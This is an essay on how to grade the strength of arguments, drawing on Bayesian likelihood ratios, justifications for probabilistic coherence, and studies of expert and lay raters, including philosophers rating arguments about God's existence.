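In a hypothetical set of a hundred drugs, fifty are safe and fifty are harmful. All the safe drugs have clean trials, and so do twenty-five of the harmful ones. So of the seventy-five drugs with clean trials, fifty, or two-thirds, are safe.

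The strength of the argument lies in the likelihood ratio, P(e | C) / P(e | ¬C). Here it is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Bayes' rule becomes very simple if we write probabilities as odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. Ten independent clean trials have a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which takes odds of 1 to 1 up to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 0.999. The same calculation grades other versions of the argument:

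| Evidence that the drug is safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run a trial | 1 | 0.50 |
| One sloppy trial, which would catch a harmful drug 10% of the time | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| One clean trial of the original kind | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ten independent sloppy trials | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| Ten clean trials with a 10% chance of a shared flaw that hides all side effects | 9.9 | 0.91 |
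| Ten independent clean trials | 1,024 | 0.999 |

All six arguments have the same logical form, so they can't be distinguished by logic alone. The fifth shows how much the ratio depends on whether the trials are independent. If there is a 10% chance that every trial left out the patients most at risk, no number of clean trials can push the ratio above 10.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1 that the drug is safe will reach 0.18 after one clean trial, while someone who starts at 0.5 will reach 0.67. They disagree about the drug but can agree that the trial doubles the odds. A grader for a stress test needs a measure like this so that her grade doesn't depend on whether she already believes the conclusion.

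Hahn uses the ratio to explain why some supposed fallacies are bad arguments and others are good. It is a bad argument to say that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. Nobody could have proved it even if there were no ghosts, so the ratio is close to 1. An appeal to authority is strong if the authority would be much less likely to make the claim were it false. The teacher in the Nijmegen experiment who vouched for their own improved teaching might well have done so even if it hadn't improved. Evidence doesn't have to involve a cause. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, so shoe size is some evidence of reading ability.

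A standard that always agreed with our intuitions would be of little use for checking them. Hahn says that probability theory can correct intuition, and her list of fallacies includes one of the best-known cases, the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose police find DNA at a crime scene in a city where 100,001 people could have left it. The culprit is sure to match, and so will one in 10,000 innocent people. The police pick out someone who matches and have no other evidence. Many people would conclude that this person is almost certainly guilty. But about ten innocent people in the city also match, so the probability of guilt is only 1 in 11. The argument is very strong, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but its conclusion is still probably false.

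### Why follow Bayes' rule?

Two mathematical arguments support Bayesian grades without relying on how well the grades fit our sense of good arguments. If that fit were the only reason to trust the grades, using them would be an indirect appeal to intuition.

The first concerns sure losses. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.7 to a drug being safe and 0.5 to it not being safe. She would consider 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the drug is safe, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it isn't. If she buys both for £1.20, she is certain to lose 20p, because exactly one ticket will pay out. If her probabilities added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could make a sure profit by buying the tickets from her. The general theorem is that anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept some set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

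Hahn argues that we bet whenever we choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, as a patient does when deciding whether to take the drug. If so, a sensible person can't just refuse the bets, and the theorem is relevant even to people who never gamble. The patient is unlikely, however, to meet anyone who exploits her.

The accuracy argument doesn't rely on a bookmaker. It measures the error of a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Forecasters call this the Brier score. If the drug is safe, the total error of the woman with the tickets is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it isn't, her error is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. If she had lowered both probabilities by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, the errors would have been 0.32 and 0.72. Her beliefs are therefore less accurate than these alternatives whether or not the drug is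 safe. For every set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

Squared error also favours updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Of the seventy-five drugs with clean trials, two-thirds are safe. Someone who gives each a 0.67 probability of being safe has an average squared error of 0.22. If she ignores the trials and stays at 0.5, her error is 0.25. If she jumps to 0.9, it is 0.28.

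The theorem depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, she would do best by declaring all seventy-five drugs certainly safe. That is a reason to reject plain distance as a measure of accuracy, but the choice of measure is still a premise that someone could dispute. Hahn presents the justification as conditional, saying that people should be Bayesian if they want to minimize inaccuracy measured by squared error.

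Neither argument determines which probabilities a person should start with. She can obey every law of probability and still be confident that the Earth is flat, if her other beliefs are consistent with that. A grader therefore needs another source for likelihoods. For drug trials, she can look up how often similar trials missed side effects that were discovered later. Hahn thinks it is unrealistic to expect a measure of argument quality to establish the premises as well.

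### One moral argument, step by step

Moral arguments make this limit easy to see. Here again, in slightly fuller form, is Rachels's case against factory-farmed meat:

- It is wrong to cause great suffering without a good enough reason.
- Factory farming causes great suffering.
- Buying the meat makes the buyer party to that suffering.
- Enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason.
- So it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat.

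A grader might start with clarity. "Party to" could mean that the purchase causes more suffering or only that the buyer benefits from suffering that has already happened. The first premise is about causing suffering, so we take the causal meaning. None of the premises contradicts another.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the buyer may have reasons other than taste, such as being short of money or having trouble getting enough protein. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the buyer has no other good enough reason. This addition makes the argument valid. Every premise is also relevant, because the conclusion would no longer follow if any of them were removed. The grader can establish all this without any opinion about meat.

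She can also examine the factual premises. Hens that suffer in crowded cages are more likely to injure themselves there and leave whenever they can than hens that don't, so observing this behavior would give a likelihood ratio above 1. Whether purchases cause suffering depends on how they affect supply. Leaving one chicken on the shelf usually changes nothing, because shops order in bulk. But if one purchase in a thousand triggers an order for a thousand more birds, each purchase adds one bird on average. A committed meat-eater and a vegetarian could make the same estimates. Only the word "great" implies a value judgment, which the grader can avoid by describing the suffering in detail.

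The remaining claim, that taste is not a good enough reason, is what people who disagree about meat mostly disagree about. Whether the grader marks it acceptable or unacceptable, she takes a side on the judgment under test.

Someone grading a moral argument could give its evidence a likelihood ratio, but the numbers would depend on her view of whether moral feelings are a guide to moral truth. Suppose the evidence is that most people feel uneasy when they watch animals being slaughtered. She has to compare how probable this unease would be if pleasure did not justify the suffering with how probable it would be if it did. If she trusts moral feelings, she might say the unease is twice as probable in the first case. If she puts it down to squeamishness, which films of surgery also provoke, she will say it is equally probable in both, a ratio of 1. She can't estimate these probabilities from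 past cases, because there is no record of moral claims with agreed answers.

The grader can also check whether a reader's judgments are consistent. A reader who condemns dogfighting probably thinks that the spectators' enjoyment doesn't justify the dogs' suffering. If she also thinks that enjoying chicken justifies the hens' suffering, she needs a relevant difference between the two cases. The grader can point this out but cannot say which judgment the reader should give up.

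The same kind of check works with probabilities. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. Suppose a reader gives the five premises probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Their chances of being false add up to 0.32, so she should give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.68. If she gives it 0.3, her beliefs are incoherent, and she is open to the sure loss described above. She could repair them by raising the conclusion's probability to 0.68, or by lowering that of the premise about taste from 0.9 to 0.5, which reduces the minimum for the conclusion to 0.28. Neither logic nor probability theory favours one repair over the other.

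### Validity relative to a worldview

One response is to grade each argument separately for people with different values. Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, describe a system that does this with political arguments. They wrote profiles of six worldviews, including libertarian, religious-conservative and communist ones, listing the core values, principles and definitions of each. Given an argument, a language model predicts how someone with each worldview would respond to it. They call the underlying idea "conditional validity", meaning that whether a conclusion is valid depends partly on the values and definitions people bring to it.

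Logicians would say that the validity of an argument from fixed premises doesn't depend on who evaluates it. A libertarian and a social democrat differ instead in which premises they accept. They may also mean different things by "freedom", and then the same sentence expresses two different arguments.

The system first tests whether the premises support the claim, setting values aside, and then separately tests whether the claim agrees with each worldview's principles. For instance, the premise that a universal basic income provides a financial safety net supports the claim that it would reduce poverty. That claim fits the social-democratic profile and conflicts with the libertarian one. Only the test for support grades the argument, because even a terrible argument can have a conclusion that fits libertarian principles perfectly.

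Stieger and colleagues evaluated whether people found the analyses useful and clear, but not whether the analyses were correct. Three philosophy students also rated the worldview profiles, and in 39% of cases their ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. All participants, including the students, described themselves as politically centrist, so no libertarian or communist checked the profile of their own view.

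A stress test could improve on this idea by dropping the ready-made worldviews. Before the test, an experimenter can ask each participant how probable she finds a list of premises, mixed in with others so that the argument isn't obvious. The grader then certifies only that the argument is valid and that this participant accepted its premises. The grader doesn't have to decide whether taste justifies suffering. But the grade varies from person to person because it depends on which premises each participant accepts, though not on what she thinks of the conclusion. A valid argument from false premises would get a high grade if she believed them.

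### Do readers agree with the grades?

When arguments are graded by a normative criterion rather than a pretest, the materials haven't necessarily failed if readers don't prefer the "strong" argument. If the grades are right, the result can be a finding about the readers.

Untrained readers seem to have the criteria. Schellens and colleagues interviewed 108 people with no training in argumentation, asking them to produce or rank strong and weak arguments and explain their choices. People mentioned relevance and acceptability, but also the points that critical questions would raise for that type of argument, such as whether an authority was an expert, whether an analogy compared similar things, and whether a measure would work. They knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, so the study shows what people can do when they try.

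In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) asked 235 people how far they accepted 30 claims that some outcome was desirable. Each claim came with an argument from analogy, authority or consequences, and the experimenters had built violations of particular criteria into the arguments. Violations of most, but not all, of the criteria affected acceptance.

A later experiment, *The impact of normative argument quality variations on claim acceptance* (2024), had a more mixed result. Better arguments led to higher acceptance among 231 British participants but not among 237 Americans. An effect of much the same size can be statistically significant in one sample and not in another, so this difference doesn't establish that Britons are better judges of arguments.

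In 2025, a Swedish survey experiment asked 1,217 people to rate how well the premises of six arguments, three strong and three weak, supported their conclusions. The source was an expert on ageing in the strong argument for offering driving lessons to people over seventy, and an expert on cosmology in the weak one. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, strong arguments scored 0.15 higher on average than weak ones, a little under half a standard deviation.

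The average conceals large differences between types of argument. These are the scores from participants who had received no advice on how to judge arguments:

| | Weak version | Strong version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arguments | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Arguments from authority | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Arguments from consequences | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Non-political arguments | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
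| Political arguments | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

There were only eight pairs of arguments, so one odd pair could account for much of this. Other participants received a short lesson on critical questions, with reminders along the way. They rated weak arguments 0.08 lower than people without the lesson did, but also rated strong arguments 0.04 lower. The lesson widened the gap between strong and weak arguments from 0.14 to 0.18, but it also made people harsher on both.

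The small gap for political arguments is consistent with psychological research on bias. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen, in *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, graded arguments by established criteria and found that 249 participants made more errors when the grade conflicted with their own beliefs. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, readers rated good arguments highest, but among the bad ones they preferred those whose evidence partly contradicted the claim over those that appealed to authority.

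Readers who disagree with a grade may have missed a flaw in the argument or let their politics decide, or the grade may be wrong. If they were rating the claim rather than the argument, they may also have noticed the flaw but accepted the claim for other reasons.

The graders may have been wrong about the Swedish arguments from consequences. In one of these arguments, both the strong and the weak version begin with the premise that diets rich in fibre reduce the risk of cancer, and both conclude that people who want to avoid cancer should eat fibre. The strong version adds that fibre stops the intestines from absorbing cancer-causing substances, while the weak version adds only that fibre prevents tumours, which repeats the first premise. A reader who doubts the first premise has more reason to believe it in the strong version, which says how fibre might work. But the researchers asked how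 well the premises support the conclusion. A reader who takes the first premise as given already has nearly all the support that either version offers, so she can reasonably score them almost the same. Two of the other three weak arguments from consequences repeat their first premise in the same way. The difference of 0.06 may therefore reflect a mistake by the graders at least as much as one by the readers.

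## Do experts grade arguments on their merits?

Logic and probability theory don't settle whether a premise is acceptable or how much support is enough. A grader has to decide, and she can make mistakes, as the Swedish researchers may have done with their argument about fibre. One remedy is to have several people who assess arguments for a living make these decisions, so that individual mistakes cancel out.

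A panel of philosophers has an advantage over a pretest, because philosophers would probably have noticed the planted flaws that almost none of the Nijmegen students mentioned. But a philosopher may give Rachels's article a high grade because it supports its conclusion well, or just because they like the conclusion.

### From eight opinions to an answer key

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used a panel in their Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997. The test measures how well people judge arguments on subjects they have opinions about. In each of its 23 items, a fictional man called Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Participants take the stated facts as true and rate Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

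Members of The Philosophy Forum discuss one of the items in *How to test rationality?*. In the item, Dale wants the government to keep developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. A critic replies that finishing the engine will cost more than $2 billion. Dale answers that the government has already spent $4 billion, and that it would be foolish to waste that money by stopping.

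To make the answer key, Stanovich and West collected ratings from eight people: three philosophers at the University of Toronto, three at UC Berkeley, and themselves. The median of the eight ratings became the correct answer for each item. The experts agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.74 between pairs of raters. Stanovich and West had written the items, but they agreed with the philosophers about as closely as the philosophers agreed with one another.

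The key for the jet engine is 1.5, and participants gave it 1.93 on average. Since experts could choose only whole numbers, a median of 1.5 means that four of them rated Dale's answer "very weak" and the other four rated it higher. One forum member thinks the four who rated it higher were wrong. The $4 billion is gone whether or not the project continues, so it is no reason to spend another $2 billion to save $1.5 billion. The engine might keep saving fuel after the ten years, but Dale doesn't mention that. A grader can work this out without a panel and reach a better answer than the panel's.

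Other items have a key of 2.5, which means half the experts thought Dale's answer weak or very weak and the other half thought it strong or very strong. The same forum member compares this to writing a maths test by asking ten mathematicians for the answers and taking the median whenever they disagree. The comparison is a little unfair, because the strength of an argument comes in degrees and the answer to a sum doesn't. But a median can be calculated even when the experts split evenly, so an experimenter should publish the individual ratings along with it.

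### Separating quality from opinion

Participants in the Argument Evaluation Test also say how far they agree with Dale's original beliefs. For each participant, Stanovich and West then look for the equation that best predicts her 23 ratings:

rating = constant + b₁ × key + b₂ × her own opinion

If her ratings, her opinions and the experts' key are rescaled to have the same spread, the weight b₁ shows how closely her ratings follow the key with her opinions held fixed, and b₂ shows how closely they follow her opinions with the key held fixed. Her score on the test is b₁, which depends on the correlations between her ratings and the key (r₁), her ratings and her opinions (r₂), and her opinions and the key (r₃).

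b₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Suppose a rater ignores the arguments and rates Dale's answers only by whether she shares his beliefs, so r₂ is 1. Dale happens to argue rather better for the beliefs she shares, and r₃ is 0.5. Her ratings then also have a correlation of 0.5 with the key, which makes her look fairly discerning. But b₁ is (0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0, which is the right score for someone who ignored the arguments.

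Muenchow, Richter and colleagues call the test a well-established measure of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by its conclusion. Each person gives only 23 ratings, so each score has a margin of error of about ±0.4, and the test compares groups more reliably than individuals. Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, tended to do better on the test, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 in two samples.

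The equation corrects for the participants' opinions but not the experts'. If most of the panel favoured gun control and graded Dale's arguments for it generously, a participant who judged those arguments correctly would disagree with the panel's grades and lose marks. Her score measures how closely she agrees with the eight experts after allowing for her own opinions, so whether it measures how well she judges arguments depends on how well the experts judged them.

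### How closely three experts agree

Agreement between experts is the usual evidence that a panel is measuring something real. Computational linguists have studied it in detail using the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus, which contains 320 short texts from online debates on 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) explains that three experts, who all co-wrote the paper that introduced the corpus, rated every text they considered an argument. They scored each one from 1 to 3 on fifteen qualities, including cogency (acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises), effectiveness (whether the text would persuade its audience) and overall quality.

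Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The experts reached 0.51 on overall quality, 0.44 on cogency and 0.26 on emotional appeal. These figures overstate how well the three experts agreed, because each one covers only the two who agreed most on that quality.

All three experts gave the same overall score to 44% of the texts, and at least two gave the same score to 94%. The 44% is better evidence that they were judging something in common, because with three raters and three possible scores, two will often match by chance. If each expert had drawn scores at random in the proportions of the final majority scores (half 1s, 42% 2s and 8% 3s), at least two would have matched on about 90% of the texts, and all three on about 20%.

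One text supports banning plastic bottles on the grounds that they pollute the land, contain only filtered tap water and earn big companies a "1000%" profit. Three experts gave the text effectiveness scores of 3, 2 and 1.

A stress test needs only a ranking, so how often experts put two arguments in the same order may matter more. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.55 between pairs of Dagstuhl experts. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.5 means that two experts put a pair of arguments in the same order about three times as often as in opposite orders.

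Agreement between graders gives a rough estimate of how much their errors lower the responsiveness score D. Suppose two graders sort arguments into strong and weak, half the arguments are really strong, and each grader independently gets a share e of them wrong. Their alpha will be about (1 − 2e)². The errors multiply D by (1 − 2e), which is about the square root of alpha. With an alpha of 0.51, that factor is 0.71 and each expert is wrong about 14% of the time, so a true D of 0.40 will appear as 0.29 if one expert does the grading. Using three such experts is clearly worthwhile, because their majority vote is wrong less than 6% of the time and D appears as 0.36.

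The estimate assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, so that errors lower their agreement. A shared error raises agreement while making the grades worse. The Dagstuhl experts had some opportunity to develop shared habits. Seven of the researchers first rated twenty other texts and agreed poorly, with an alpha of at most 0.22 on any quality. They then discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and three of them went on to rate the corpus. The clearer guidelines may have made them more accurate, or may have taught them the same conventions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) states that the three were chosen because they had agreed in the trial, which would inflate the later agreement figures, but the corpus's creators say they chose them for their availability.

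The experts also seem to have found it hard to separate argument quality from persuasiveness. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81 across the corpus, almost as high as the correlation of either with overall quality. The more likely explanation is that an expert forms a general impression of a text, which then influences all fifteen scores. It is also possible that cogent arguments really do persuade the readers of debate websites, but the Nijmegen results make that doubtful.

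Crowd workers came close to the experts when enough of them rated each text. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reports that ten crowd workers rated each of 200 arguments from the same corpus, and that their average scores agreed with the experts' at levels as high as 0.55. An average of ten ratings is much steadier than a single rating, so this doesn't mean one crowd worker is as good as one expert. In a larger collection with different experts, agreement reached 0.53 on texts from question-and-answer forums but only 0.21 on texts from debate forums.

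Arguments from debate forums may be harder to grade on their merits because raters have stronger opinions about the topics. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of argument quality datasets, mentions one whose creators recorded each worker's stance on the topic because it was likely to affect the ratings. Expert panels need the same record. Without it, nobody can tell whether two experts agree because they both judged well or because they share a stance on the topic.

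### Philosophers on the existence of God

The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt did record their raters' beliefs. In a survey published in 2016, they asked 802 people, most of them philosophers, to rate eight arguments for God's existence and eight against it. Each argument could earn up to 5 points. Theists gave the arguments for God's existence an average total of 25.5 out of 40, while atheists gave them 13.4.

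The two groups were furthest apart on arguments like the cosmological argument (that the universe must have a cause or explanation outside itself, which is God). Theists gave it 3.92 and atheists 1.85. They hardly differed on the argument from evil (that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering), which theists gave 3.50 and atheists 3.76.

Anyone who wanted an expert grade for the cosmological argument would naturally ask specialists in the philosophy of religion. In the survey, 73% of these specialists were theists and 17% were atheists. Among the other respondents, 23.9% were theists and 52.4% atheists. If we leave out agnostics and others who were neither, and assume that theists give the same ratings whatever their specialism, and atheists likewise, then a panel's average grade is

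share of theists × theists' rating + share of atheists × atheists' rating

Among those who took a side, theists make up 73 / (73 + 17) = 81% of specialists and 23.9 / (23.9 + 52.4) = 31% of non-specialists. The specialists' grade for the cosmological argument is therefore 0.81 × 3.92 + 0.19 × 1.85, or about 3.5, and the non-specialists' grade is 0.31 × 3.92 + 0.69 × 1.85, or about 2.5.

| | Theists | Atheists | Specialist panel | Panel of other respondents |
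|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological argument (out of 5) | 3.92 | 1.85 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Argument from evil (out of 5) | 3.50 | 3.76 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| All eight arguments for theism (out of 40) | 25.5 | 13.4 | 23.2 | 17.2 |

The specialists would rate the cosmological argument and the argument from evil equally strong, while the other panel would rate the argument from evil more than a point higher. Agnostics make little difference. If everyone who took neither side rated the cosmological argument halfway between theists and atheists, the specialists would give it 3.5 and the other panel 2.6. The other assumption is riskier, because atheists who have spent years on the cosmological argument may rate it higher or lower than atheists who remember it from a first-year course.

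The key can shift even more when it is the median of a small panel's grades, as Stanovich and West's was. Suppose every theist gives an argument 4 and every atheist gives it 2. A panel of eight drawn at random from the specialists who took a side would have a theist majority about 95% of the time, which would set the key at 4. A panel of eight drawn from the other respondents would have a theist majority about 7% of the time. Most of these panels would set the key at 2, and those that split evenly would set it at 3, a grade no panelist gave.

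A stress test can avoid some of this trouble because it compares arguments for the same conclusion. Theists gave the seven arguments for theism other than the cosmological argument an average of 3.1, and atheists gave them 1.7. Both groups rated the cosmological argument above the average for its side, theists by 0.8 points and atheists by 0.2, so they would rank it the same way despite disagreeing by a full point about how good it is.

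That won't hold for every pair. If theists and atheists both gave a grade of 3.0 to some other argument for theism, it would rank below the cosmological argument on the specialist panel and above it on the other. An experimenter who used the wrong panel would swap the labels and get a D with the wrong sign. Even when both panels rank the arguments the same way, an atheist who is unmoved by the cosmological argument looks stubborn if its grade is 3.5, and quite reasonable if it is lower.

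### Why believers and unbelievers disagree

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes findings like these as a correlation. She also cites an experiment by Kevin Tobia in which theists responded more positively to arguments for God's existence. One possible explanation is that people's prior beliefs bias how they grade the arguments.

But arguments are supposed to change beliefs, and if they do, the same correlation appears without any bias. Imagine 100 students with no view about God, half of whom find the cosmological argument strong. Then 35 of those 50 become theists, 10 of the 50 who find it weak become theists for other reasons, and the remaining 55 students become atheists. In a survey, 35 of the 45 theists (78%) would call the argument strong, against 15 of the 55 atheists (27%), although every student judged the argument before having any belief to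 protect.

Theists and atheists may also bring different background evidence to the argument. Hahn notes that people can assign different underlying probabilities, which determine how strong an argument is. Suppose a theist thinks a universe like ours would be ten times as likely if God exists, because she finds it hard to see how else one could come about. An atheist who thinks universes may well arise without a cause might put the ratio close to 1. Both have graded the argument correctly given their beliefs about universes, but those beliefs lead them to different grades.

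Theists rated the argument from evil at 3.50, higher than the 3.2 they gave the average argument for theism. This is evidence against the simplest kind of bias, in which theists mark down whatever threatens their belief. The ratings also don't fit well with the explanation that arguments changed people's beliefs, since most people who find the argument from evil strong should then be atheists. Background evidence seems to explain the ratings best. Both sides agree that the world contains terrible suffering, and a theist can consistently regard this as strong evidence against God while thinking that other evidence outweighs it. The raters may also have been reporting the argument's reputation, since philosophy students learn early that it is the most serious objection to theism.

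Researchers could separate these explanations by asking students to rate the arguments before they take a course in the philosophy of religion and again some years later. If the arguments change beliefs, the early ratings should predict which students become theists. If belief distorts the ratings, students who convert for unrelated reasons, such as marrying into a religious family, should later rate the arguments for theism more highly than they did at first.

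An experiment could also plant the same invalid step in an argument for God's existence and in an argument against it. No background evidence about universes can make the step valid, so if theists overlook it mostly in the argument for theism and atheists mostly in the argument against, they are biased.

Researchers could test for the influence of background evidence by asking each philosopher how probable she finds each premise, and how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were false. If theists and atheists who give the same answers also give the same grades, the disagreement comes from their beliefs about the premises. Those answers could still be biased, because someone who wants the cosmological argument to work has a reason to find its premises plausible.

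Either explanation is a problem for an experimenter who only wants a grade. If the experts are biased, some of their grades are wrong. If they differ in their background evidence, each grade may be right for the person who gave it, and the panel's average depends mostly on who was invited. Inviting equal numbers from each side doesn't solve this, because the even split is also the experimenter's choice.

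### Are experts any better than lay readers?

Experts can be compared with lay readers, who set a low standard. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann report three experiments, including the one on contradictory evidence and appeals to authority. Participants said how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, and rated the quality of good and bad arguments about them. The good arguments gave statistics or described causes. The bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to tradition or popularity.

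Participants rated the good arguments higher, but according to PsyPost, the ratings gap between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was about three times as large. Stating their opinions first might have led participants to think their opinions were supposed to count, so in the second experiment half of them rated the arguments first, which made no apparent difference.

The figure of three depends on both the materials and the readers. If the researchers had made the bad arguments more obviously bad, the effect of quality would have grown, and on less divisive topics the effect of belief would have shrunk. The labels "good" and "bad" had some support from a pretest in which 49 Americans, most of them Democrats, compared the arguments side by side. If both arguments are for the same claim, comparing them this way at least prevents the reader's opinion of the claim from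 favouring either. Expert panels could use the same method.

In the third experiment, the contradictory arguments for the left-wing and right-wing positions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. This nearly demonstrates bias, but differences in background evidence could still explain it. When an argument gives facts on both sides, readers who weigh those facts differently will find that the same sentences support different conclusions. Using an argument with a planted invalid step would rule out that explanation.

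We can't tell from this evidence whether philosophers are as biased as everyone else. The survey on God's existence compared believers with unbelievers, but it had no pairs of arguments whose quality was known in advance, so we can't say how much belief mattered to philosophers relative to quality. Researchers could find out with existing methods by giving Deans-Browne and Singmann's arguments to a few hundred philosophers.

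Some evidence does favour experts. Muenchow and colleagues note that in a 2016 study, psychological scientists were better at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and detecting fallacies than first-year psychology students, who tended to go by gut instinct and prior opinion. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, attributes the scientists' advantage to their ability to set aside what they know and judge an argument on its merits. But the arguments were at least partly related to psychology, and it's uncertain whether the scientists would have done as well on abortion or gun control.

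### Does training in philosophy protect against bias?

Philosophers have argued about their own expertise mainly because experiments found that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's judgments about philosophical cases. Some philosophers replied that professionals have spent years drawing distinctions and looking for counterexamples, so we shouldn't expect them to make the same mistakes, any more than we would expect a physicist to share a beginner's misconceptions about falling bodies. This reply is now known as the expertise defence.

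Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this defence by giving philosophers and non-philosophers a series of moral dilemmas in varying order, including some in which one person must die to save several others. The order has no bearing on what is right, but it affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the non-philosophers'. In a later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers to reflect before answering, and the order still affected them about as much as it affected non-philosophers.

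Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical about experts in general. He reads the research as showing that experts making judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance. If so, an expert's opinion is a weak reason to believe anything, including that an argument is strong.

Defenders of philosophical expertise can fairly reply to both that judging a dilemma and making a forecast are different skills from assessing an argument. A philosopher whose verdict on a trolley case depends on what she read just before it may still be very good at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. The scientists who detected fallacies better than the first-year students had presumably learned some of that skill.

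The way people become experts suggests that philosophers are better at judging an argument's structure than its premises. Chess players and weather forecasters improve because they soon find out when they were wrong. Philosophers get this kind of feedback about structure. If a student wrongly claims that an argument is valid, someone can show the mistake by describing a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. But philosophers have never had such feedback on whether the universe needs a cause, or on whether enjoying the taste of meat is a good enough reason for the animals' suffering. Years of practice on such questions may make a philosopher more fluent in defending her view but no more likely to be right.

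An experimenter can allow for this when choosing what to ask the panel. If philosophers are asked "How strong is this argument?", their answer is a single grade that combines their judgment of the steps, which they have learned to check, with their views on the premises they dispute. It would be better to ask them whether the conclusion follows, whether the argument leaves out another explanation of the evidence, and which premises an informed opponent would reject. Philosophers who disagree about meat should give similar answers to these questions. If they don't, the experimenter learns that the panel is biased before using its grades to test other people for bias.

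## Can agreement between opponents replace a neutral grader?

Suppose two philosophers, a vegetarian and a meat-eater, agree that an argument against eating meat is strong. The vegetarian may be overrating the argument because she already believes its conclusion. The meat-eater doesn't have that reason to overrate it, so her verdict is better evidence. This suggests grading by concession, where an argument counts as strong if people who reject its conclusion admit that it is strong.

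Bayes' rule shows how much more reliable a judge's verdict can be when it goes against the judge's own side. Suppose a meat-eater calls 60% of good arguments for vegetarianism strong, and 10% of bad ones, while a vegetarian calls 95% of the good ones strong, and 60% of the bad ones. If half of the arguments are good, one that the meat-eater calls strong has an 86% chance of being good, against 61% for one that the vegetarian calls strong. An argument that the vegetarian calls weak has an 89% chance of being bad, against 69% for one that the meat-eater calls weak.

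An experimenter who needs one strong and one weak argument for vegetarianism should therefore ask meat-eaters to certify the strong one and vegetarians to certify the weak one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the same reasoning to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader can learn something from it that a neutral adviser could not tell her.

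A grade based on concession, unlike a panel's average, need not depend on how many people from each side are invited. If 90% of vegetarians and 60% of meat-eaters call an argument strong, an experimenter can take the lower figure, which stays at 60% whatever the proportion of each group on the panel. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement. Under this rule, the argument from evil gets the theists' rating of 3.50 on any panel that includes both theists and atheists, because the theists rated it slightly lower than the atheists did.

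The experimenter has to record who the opponents are before they read the argument. If an argument convinces 60 of 100 meat-eaters to become vegetarians, the 40 who still eat meat will mostly be people it didn't impress. If only those 40 graded the argument, its grade would be far too low.

### Arguments that opponents won't concede

In *The Problem of Evil*, Peter van Inwagen discusses a stricter version of this test, in which an argument succeeds only if it can convert a determined opponent. He doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion can do that. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, mention a weaker requirement, that the opponent lose some confidence in her view. This is about as demanding as requiring her to concede the argument's force, since she can lose a little confidence and still think that other evidence outweighs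 the argument.

Even the weaker test has a serious flaw. An argument can be sound, meaning that it is valid and has true premises, and still fail. A committed meat-eater, for example, may reject Rachels's premise about taste and give his argument a low grade even if all its premises are true. An argument against slavery that began from the equal worth of all people would have failed among slaveholders for the same reason. Fischer and Tognazzini think that philosophy could make no progress on contentious questions if people could use only premises that their firmest opponents accept.

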